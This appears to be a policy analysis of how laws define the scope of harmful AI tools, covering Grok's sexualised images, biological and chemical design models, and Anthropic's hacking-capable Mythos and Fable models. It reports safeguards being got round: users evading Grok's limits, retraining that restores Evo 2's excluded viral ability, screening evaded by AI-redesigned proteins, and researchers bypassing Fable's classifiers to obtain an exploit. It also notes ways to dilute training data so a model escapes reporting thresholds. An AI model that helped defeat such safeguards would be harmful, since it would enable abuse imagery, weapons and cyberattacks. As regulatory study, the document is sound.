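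The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the most widely cited estimate, that Grok generated three million photorealistic sexualised images. In TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), 48 MPs repeated that figure. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG), gives the period as eleven days, which works out at roughly 190 images a minute, and reports that about 23,000 of the images depicted children.

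A group of American senators used a far lower figure, about one image a minute, in Senator Tammy Baldwin's *Senator Baldwin, Colleagues Demand Big Tech Remove Sexualized AI-Generated Images*. The two counts probably measure different things, since the senators' figure covers only non-consensual images, while "sexualised" can include pictures of people who agreed or who do not exist. Neither figure shows how many of the images were illegal. NAAG treats all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, a legal conclusion that an outside estimate can't support. Kendall's Conservative counterpart told the Commons that some of the imagery was in "a legal grey area".

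X first restricted image creation to paying subscribers. Kendall called this insulting to victims, since anyone willing to pay could carry on. On 14 January, X announced stronger measures (Enough Is Enough, *AI Deepfakes, Nudify Apps, and Legislative Efforts*, 2026). It said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block users from generating such images where they are illegal (SWGfL, *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*). AI Forensics, a nonprofit, found that users could still get round the changes (IAPP, *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*).

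Regulators acted before new laws on tools were in place. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the service. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access, according to Baker Botts' *International Regulators Draw the Line on AI-Generated Explicit Imagery*. California's attorney general opened an investigation and, on 16 January, demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to the company.

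These authorities were concerned with the images and the companies' response to them, so they did not have to establish what Grok was designed for. A Texas law that had taken effect on 1 January prohibits AI systems themselves if someone developed them "with intent" to create child abuse material or explicit deepfakes of minors. To use it against xAI, Texas would have needed evidence that the company meant Grok to produce such material.

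Existing British law also had gaps. In early February, Ofcom acknowledged that the law did not cover some harmful uses of chatbots (Hersey, 2026, *Lawmakers call on UK tech minister to introduce AI legislation*).

### How British ministers widened the nudification ban

Ministers at first described their plan as a ban on single-purpose apps. On 12 January Kendall promised to outlaw the supply of "tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, she said the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was generating fake nudes without consent, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). Onwurah replied that it was unclear whether the ban would cover "multi-purpose tools like Grok". SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, reports that the government then told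 the Lords it would enforce the ban only against apps whose "primary purpose" was nudification.

The drafters of the Budapest Convention recognised that sole purpose and primary purpose are different tests, but Grok would probably have fallen outside a ban under either. Like the campaigners, a sceptical columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* doubted that the law would apply, because Grok "wasn't 'designed' for that purpose".

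SWGfL objected that a company could avoid the law by presenting nudification as one feature among other tools, even though the harm to victims would be the same. A false claim would not necessarily succeed, because prosecutors could use the company's advertising and sales to show what customers were paying for. But the test fails when nudification really is one feature among others, as it was in Grok.

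The clause that ministers proposed on 23 February was much wider than the "sole purpose" wording of less than two months earlier. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would capture "all intimate image generators", including AI models, whether or not the people in the images had consented. On 2 March Levitt, a justice minister, told the Lords that the offence would apply "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose".

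The offence became section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and has been in force since 29 June 2026. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning fakes that appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. The accused has a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to create such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

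The phrase "for use as" still refers to a purpose, but it need not be the main purpose, and the company does not get to decide it. It can also be the supplier's purpose rather than the maker's. If a website that promises to undress anyone runs on an unaltered general-purpose image model, the website's owner supplies the model for the forbidden use, whatever its developer intended.

It is unclear whether section 99 would have covered Grok. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as covering tools that "can generate" such images, but this capability test is broader than the Act's wording. In early December 2025, a reasonable person would probably not have thought that xAI was supplying Grok for making fake nudes. By the second week of January, the company knew what users were doing and was charging for the feature, so a prosecutor could have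 argued that the circumstances had changed. xAI would then have had to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, which would have been hard before the measures of 14 January.

The two British offences therefore differ oddly in scope. A company that supplies an unaltered general-purpose product may commit an offence if the product makes fake nudes of adults, but the child-abuse offence covers only things made or adapted for abuse. One good reason for the difference is that the child-abuse offence, section 72, also punishes possession. If it covered every model able to produce such images, it would criminalise people who had installed an image generator for harmless reasons. Section 99 can be wider because it does not punish possession. But this does not justify leaving suppliers of general-purpose products out of the child-abuse offence, because Parliament could have set a wider test for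 supply than for possession.

A criminal offence also has limited reach abroad. When Baroness Bertin, a Conservative, raised the problem of foreign apps, Levitt said section 99 extends to British nationals and companies overseas, but prosecutors must generally establish British jurisdiction. Levitt expected the Online Safety Act to do more, by requiring social networks and search engines to remove content that offers the tools.

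### The European prohibition: purpose or missing safeguards

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that lawmakers had been pressing for a ban since the Grok controversy. It describes the deal as covering tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people, but the final text does not use the word "primary" and also includes a second test that does not depend on purpose.

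The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts from the output. It concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market in two situations:

- Producing the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
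- The system's design, training or abilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, so someone who gets such an image by accident does not. The regulation set the prohibition to start on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

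The prohibition covers an app built for abuse because of its purpose, but it covers a general-purpose product only if abusive output is foreseeable and safeguards are missing. The regulation's preamble says that the ban should not stop companies from developing "the technical capabilities" to generate images. An image model that could produce fake nudes is lawful if its provider has taken adequate measures to prevent this. The preamble's examples of such measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

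A safeguards condition suits software much better than artillery shells, because the maker of a phosphorus shell cannot remove the burning and keep the smoke. X announced within weeks that it had blocked the worst uses of Grok's image feature while keeping the rest, but AI Forensics found ways to bypass the safeguards. The closest equivalent for armies would be a duty to use a smoke shell without phosphorus where one is available.

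The condition is open to dispute because the article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the preamble allows measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. The preamble probably describes what regulators can realistically demand, because no filter stops every attempt. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so a company can break the rule after launch by ignoring complaints.

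Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for abuse and change its filters, but it loses that control once people have copies of the model. Under the preamble, corrective measures are therefore judged in light of how the provider released the system. The original developer's responsibility then depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. If the brief further training that removes a model's refusals counts as significant, the original developer is not responsible for the result. If it doesn't, open release of a capable image model may be very difficult to defend.

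Proving that an outcome is reproducible also requires testing, and an unauthorised test for child abuse images could itself be a crime. The EU's prohibition therefore makes an exception for lawful testing, and the British Act includes a defence for government-authorised testers. A design-purpose test avoids this difficulty because investigators can often rely on advertising or internal documents.

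If the rule had applied in January 2026, it would probably have covered Grok as a source of abuse images of children and fake nudes of adults. It would not have covered the pictures of women in bikinis that drew many of the complaints, because the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not expose intimate parts. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate cited by ComplexDiscovery, objects to another limit, the requirement that the person be identifiable. A rule that closes the gap left by a purpose test can therefore still leave gaps through its definition of the harm.

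The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the prohibitions are meant to address real harms but says that legislators rushed them, even though the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Enforcement may be uneven, because only eight member states had named the authorities to police the ban by the time Parliament voted in June. Uneven enforcement matters less for Grok than for small nudification apps, because under the amended Act the Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X.

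### What the narrow test protects

The best argument for a narrow test is that almost any image software can help someone make a fake nude, as photo editors did long before image models existed. A rule based on capability alone could cover those editors, general-purpose image models, virtual try-on programs for clothes shoppers and systems that produce anatomical pictures for doctors. Under a purpose test, an honest developer can know before release that its product is lawful. A British minister made the related argument in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026) that AI is a general-purpose technology and that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use".

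Levitt added that criminal law should very rarely punish accidents. Kidron replied that someone who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Both have a point, but about different kinds of rule. It would be unjust to imprison a developer who could not have foreseen the misuse. But food companies have to check for contamination even though nobody designs food to be poisonous, and Kidron's amendment would have imposed a similar duty.

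The argument for the narrow purpose test is strong against a pure capability test, but much weaker against the European wording. That wording does not cover a photo editor with no AI in it, and an image generator with adequate safeguards remains lawful whatever it could do without them. But it leaves developers less certain, since they have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough and keep judging as users find ways round them. That burden seems reasonable for large companies with staff to do the work. It may deter a volunteer from publishing a small image model, and a purpose test would not impose it.

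Defining a technology by its purpose still works well against the apps themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on removing intimate images, on 19 May 2026 and then sent warning letters to nudification services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. The companies face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

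### Copying voices and likenesses

American laws on voice cloning have kept closer to the older test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people against unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness. People who publish such copies are liable, and so is anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The lawsuits are civil, so a mistake about a tool's purpose can cost its maker money but cannot lead to prison.

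The Tennessee test is harder to evade than one based on purpose alone because it includes "function", and a court can see what a program does without asking why someone wrote it. But a voice cloner has the same function whether an audiobook narrator copies her own voice or a fraudster copies a stranger's. A court therefore has to decide whether the program's main function is copying voices or copying them without permission. The Act threatens every voice cloner under the first reading, but may cover only services that openly offer famous people's voices under the second.

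The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It covers products that are "primarily designed" to make unauthorised digital replicas of specifically identified people, have little other commercial use, or are marketed by their sellers for that purpose. These alternatives come from American copyright law. A program built to sing in one star's voice would meet the first test. A general voice cloner probably would not, since its makers designed it to copy anyone. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

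Critics object to the bill from the opposite side to SWGfL. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2025 that the bill's limits would do little to reassure developers, because a rights holder could threaten them with an allegation alone. A narrow definition protects a small company only if the company can afford to argue about the definition in court.

| Law | What brings a tool under it | A general-purpose product with weak safeguards | Status |
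|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Someone made or adapted it for child abuse images | Outside, unless someone adapts it | Not yet in force in July 2026 |
| UK, section 99 | A reasonable person would say that someone made or supplied it for fake intimate images | Arguable, with a defence of all reasonable steps | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Covered | Starting date set for 2 December 2026 |
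| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Primary purpose or function is unauthorised copying of a person | Probably outside | In force since July 2024 |
| US, NO FAKES bill | Primarily designed or marketed for unauthorised replicas, or little other commercial use | Probably outside | Reintroduced in April 2025 |

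## Biological and chemical AI models: defining scope by training data

Unlike nudification apps, which are advertised for a harmful purpose, drug-discovery software has a good one, but it can also be used to search for poisons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed possible medicines and penalized molecules that a model predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on the risks of new technology, its staff reversed the penalty so that the software favored toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the experiment in 2022 as a warning and withheld the details someone would need to repeat it.

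A toxicity model estimates how harmful a molecule is likely to be, based on measurements of other molecules. Sorting a thousand molecules by that estimate puts the safest at one end of the list, where a drug developer would look, and the most poisonous at the other, where a poisoner would look. The company could not have removed the dangerous ability and kept the useful one, because drug developers need the model to identify poisons so that they can rule them out as medicines.

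Nobody made any of the new molecules, and some may be impossible to make and others harmless. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the particular molecules were toxic. The first finding matters more to a drafter. A design-purpose test would exempt the software because its makers designed it to find medicines. A clause on "adapted" tools, like the one in the Budapest Convention, might cover the reversed copy, but anyone who has the original can make that change in private. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion would apply once someone made one of the molecules without a permitted reason, but it covers chemicals, not the software that proposes them.

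### What "primarily" measured in the 2023 order

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023) used training data to set which biological models a reporting rule covered. The rule required companies to tell the federal government how they trained and secured powerful models, and how those models did on tests for dangerous abilities. The order described the models of concern by capability, such as making it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. But until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on two compute thresholds. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

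Biological sequence data are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A protein, for instance, is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each amino acid as a letter. A model can learn from billions of these strings much as a language model learns from text.

Protocol III uses "primarily" to rank a munition's purposes, but the order used it to describe the make-up of the training data, and the developer's aim was irrelevant. A company that trained a large protein model to design vaccines would have had to report it, while one that trained a model of the same size on chemistry papers would not, even if it wanted to make poisons. An auditor could apply the test by looking at the training data.

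The order does not explain why it used a proxy, but the likely reason is that a developer knows its data and approximate computation before training starts. Measuring the hazardous capability directly would require prompting a finished model for dangerous designs, and possibly making them to find out whether they work.

The lower threshold reflected the size of biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred of them, found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. That was far more than most biological models but about as much as GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold. A single threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of these models.

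### How a mixed model escapes the lower threshold

Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large collections of protein and gene sequences. Most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply.

The same would be true of much larger models. A model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about seven billion protein sequences. If an average sequence has 250 amino acids and each counts as one token, those sequences come to less than two trillion tokens. A developer could therefore include every known protein in the training data, and more than four-fifths of it would still be text. The lower threshold would not apply to this model, even though its training used a hundred times that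 number of operations, and the model would also escape the general threshold, which is ten times higher than the number it used.

A developer could also avoid the reporting requirement by diluting the biological data with ordinary text. xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion protein tokens. If its developers had added 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, biological data would have made up less than half the total. Training would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the general threshold. The developers would not have had to report the new model, even though it would have been trained on all the same proteins with twice the computation.

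Few companies would double the cost of training just to avoid writing a report. But developers have since found a better reason to mix text with biological data, which is that people can then instruct the model in ordinary language. *AMix-2* (2026), a paper from Chinese research institutes, presents a model that handles both words and protein sequences, so it can answer questions about proteins and design new ones. Whether such a model is "primarily" biological would depend on how someone counted its training data.

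Training in stages causes another difficulty. The developers of Llama-molinst-protein-7b took a general language model and trained it further on instructions about proteins. Its data are mostly text if both stages count. If only the second stage counts, the data may be mostly biological, but that stage used very little computation. The model falls below the threshold either way.

The data test also had gaps. Urbina's software was trained on chemical structures, not biological sequences, so the lower threshold could not have applied to it however much computation it used. Some protein design programs are trained mainly on three-dimensional structures, and it is unclear whether these count as sequence data.

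These gaps matter less for the largest general-purpose models, because the general threshold would have covered those anyway. Neither threshold covered models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations on data that included a large minority of biological data. These models could be as capable in biology as the specialised models that had to be reported, or more so.

### After the order's revocation

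President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Later measures dealt with other parts of the problem. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for government specialists to evaluate the most advanced AI models for biological and other security risks.

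In November 2025 another order set up the Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science. It requires "rigorous vetting and authorization procedures" for outside researchers who use the programme's resources, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. This vetting may keep some people from using sensitive government data and models, but it doesn't affect a company that trains a biological model on its own computers.

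California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps with biological weapons. But it applies only to models trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output", so it would not cover a model trained only on DNA, however large. The EU's rules on general-purpose models leave out specialised models for a similar reason. None of these measures has a lower threshold for biological data, so they now place fewer duties on specialised models than on general ones, the opposite of the 2023 order's purpose.

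### Rating tools by what they can do

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried a more direct approach, assessing 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools for their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning the tool should be assessed case by case. The other 29 fell below both levels. Some of the Red tools predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which vaccine designers also want to know.

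According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, the index rates a tool by how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. These criteria do not include the developer's purpose or the amount of computation used in training. A small program can therefore be rated Red even if a huge one that only sorts harmless bacteria is not.

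This is a better guide to danger than the order's data test, but it would be difficult to use as a legal definition. The ratings depend on expert judgement, and the published index does not name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But developers need to know whether a rule covers their tools before they can comply with it.

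The index also describes the tools at only one point in time. RAND is building an observatory that will track new tools continuously, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that will let developers enter a model's characteristics and estimate its risk. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. A regulator could use ratings like these to decide which models to examine first, much as chemical weapons inspectors use their schedules, while the legal duty depends on something a developer can check.

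### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

Some developers have left viral sequences out of their training data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, had already removed viral sequences and certain toxins from the training data for the publicly downloadable version of its ESM3 model.

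Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so by the usual formula its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the order's lower threshold. The order had lapsed a month earlier. Had it still applied, the lower threshold would have covered Evo 2 even with the viruses left out, because all the remaining data were biological. It would not have covered a general model trained on a complete collection of dangerous viruses if the training data also included enough ordinary text. The lower threshold applied based on the share of biological data, although the danger depends much more on which biological data are used.

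A rule could instead cover any model trained on listed categories of sensitive data, whatever their share of the total. Developers could no longer avoid the rule by diluting sensitive data with other data, and most biologists would be unaffected. Only 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, come from viruses by Epoch AI's count, and only some of those viruses cause disease. Drafters would still need to decide what to list, and a regulator would need access to records of the training data.

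Leaving data out hinders researchers who study the missing viruses to develop treatments. It is also a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training on viral data restored some of the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to exclude. A rule based on the original training data would also have to cover further training, or an altered copy would keep the original's status under the rule.

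### General-purpose models that design proteins

A test based on training data assumes that a model's biological skill comes from training on mainly biological data. In *Global Risk Index*, a January 2026 presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) described biological design tools as "a different threat surface" from language models. Evidence from later that year makes this separation harder to maintain.

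OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to attach to five target proteins. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for every target, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but the figures are only roughly comparable because they come from separate laboratory studies. In both studies, other specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for the shapes and helped choose which candidates to test, so neither figure measures shape design alone.

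The general models did better at other tasks. They redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the standard, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

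General-purpose models now match or beat a well-known specialised program at some design tasks and trail it at others. Results are similar for predicting which variants of a protein work best. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) report in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* that the best of thirteen general-purpose models tested on the PG-LLM benchmark beat most specialised programs that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised program.

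Mungall and Joachimiak ran their own tests of how well AI models read protein sequences. They gave models the sequences of 20 working enzymes, and then the same sequences with one essential amino acid changed. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon judged all the originals, and none of the altered copies, to be active. The two Claude models also took a control test, in which they correctly ignored changes at positions with no known function. The results show real skill, but the study did not compare the models with specialised tools.

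Mungall and Joachimiak's results also complicate a rule based on training data. Xinming Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen had found that the two Claude models could predict the next amino acid in a protein about as well as dedicated protein models, and inferred that Anthropic had trained Claude on protein sequences at scale. Outsiders have to make such inferences when a company does not publish its training data. In Mungall and Joachimiak's smaller rerun, the Claude models scored lower but still did better on real proteins than on scrambled ones, at least at the higher effort setting. Gemini 4 Neon did no better on real proteins than on scrambled ones, although it had passed the enzyme test. This is weak evidence, since they ran Neon only at a low effort setting for this task, but it suggests that a model can be useful in biology without showing the usual sign of having learned from many sequences.

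General models can also run the specialised ones. Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude models installed open-source design programs, chose how to use them and delivered finished designs without human help on any scientific decision. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27%) attached to their targets. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. This was not a novice's experiment, since experts had written Claude about 16,000 words of instructions and the largest campaigns had computing budgets of $50,000. But Anthropic published the instructions, and it says that any laboratory could now run a similar campaign.

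A rule that sorts models one at a time would miss this combination. Claude is not primarily a biological model, and many of the programs it ran are too small to meet a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading AI developers, warns that such pairings may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each part alone. Restricting access to a specialised program may also achieve less than it used to. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The testers worked with OpenAI's biological content filters off, so ordinary users might not get the same help.

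This work concerns proteins for medicine and research, and a protein that attaches to a target is not a weapon. The experiments show that a general model no longer needs a mainly biological training set to have biological ability. They do not measure how much a model would help someone cause harm, which leading developers try to test when they set capability thresholds for their own models.

### Why many biologists want narrow rules

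Protein designers worry that a rule broad enough to cover every risky model would mostly burden harmless work. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists, including David Baker, whose laboratory created RFdiffusion, signed a statement on the responsible use of AI in protein design. They wrote that the benefits of current tools "far outweigh the potential for harm", and promised to evaluate risks and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Baker and others have argued that controls should concentrate on DNA synthesis, because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

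The make-up of the field partly supports their worry. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of biological models are free to download, and many come from universities. A university group with two programmers might stop releasing its models if it had to handle compliance. Such groups use these models to predict how a mutation causes disease or to design enzymes for industry. A test based on "biological sequence data" treats that work the same as research on dangerous viruses.

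The 2023 order was a poor example of the danger they describe, though, because it reached only companies with very large models and mainly required them to report. The objection would be much stronger against a licensing system with the same scope, or against a lower threshold. It is weaker against a rule limited to sensitive data. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that safety tests should be mandatory, but only for models trained with very large resources or on especially sensitive biological data.

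NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk and check that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate reason. A vaccine laboratory could keep using a powerful model that unvetted users could not download. This suits tools whose good and bad uses require the same capabilities, but developers who adopt it can't release their riskiest models without restrictions. Managed access also can't recall copies that people already have.

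Screening DNA orders is useful whichever model produced the design, and it doesn't require anyone to classify software. But it depends on suppliers recognising a dangerous sequence. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some suppliers' screening software. The suppliers improved the software before publication, and it then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions. Screening DNA orders also does nothing about toxic chemicals, the danger in Urbina's experiment.

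## General-purpose models with hacking skills

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell openly. By November anyone could pay to use a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, while vetted organisations could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Because the two products differ only in their safeguards and customers, they are a good test of different ways to set a rule's scope.

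### What the first Mythos model could do

According to Epoch AI, an attacker needs to be able to find a flaw in a program and develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not, such as run the attacker's code. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on both skills.

The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model comes from a test on the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programming language of web pages, and the browser's makers had since repaired them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model could turn those flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. The test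 used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits would not necessarily have worked against a complete browser.

In a second test, the researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

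Anthropic's researchers also had the model look for previously unknown flaws, so that it could not have memorised the answers. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Some of the company's engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

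Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. When it published the results, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it could not give details for outsiders to check. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Outside tests support the main claim. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up from earlier ones and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. But it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI looked at about fifteen public benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

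### Whether Anthropic designed the skill

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to do any of this. They call its skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos-class models, also without explicit training for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

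The account is plausible, but "explicitly" does not rule out training on security problems. A developer may include them among the hard programming problems it rewards a model for solving, without aiming to teach it hacking. Only internal records, like those the film studios obtained from RealNetworks, could show how many security problems were included, and outsiders do not have those records.

The statement also covers only the first model. From April 2026 Anthropic knew what further general training was likely to produce. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall cyber skills of any model it had released, according to Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). Knowing that a skill will come is different from designing for it, a distinction that makers of phosphorus smoke shells could also draw. Still, the claim that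 the skill is a by-product is weaker when a company sells that skill to security teams.

Outsiders already describe Fable 5's purpose differently from Anthropic. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the model was "built to help with advanced cybersecurity work", while Anthropic presents it as a model for general use and blocks much of that work. Anthropic's description fits the product better, but a design-purpose test would turn every such disagreement into a legal question.

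### From a closed preview to two products

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies, and refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous skills (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting access. Project Glasswing, the programme that provided this access, let organisations find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others, and Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. About 150 organisations had received the preview by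 June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Anthropic's system card calls them "two configurations" of one new model. They differ mainly in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and stop the main model from answering. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although the testers were not trying to get round them.

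Three days later the US government applied export controls to both products, which barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut off access for all customers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

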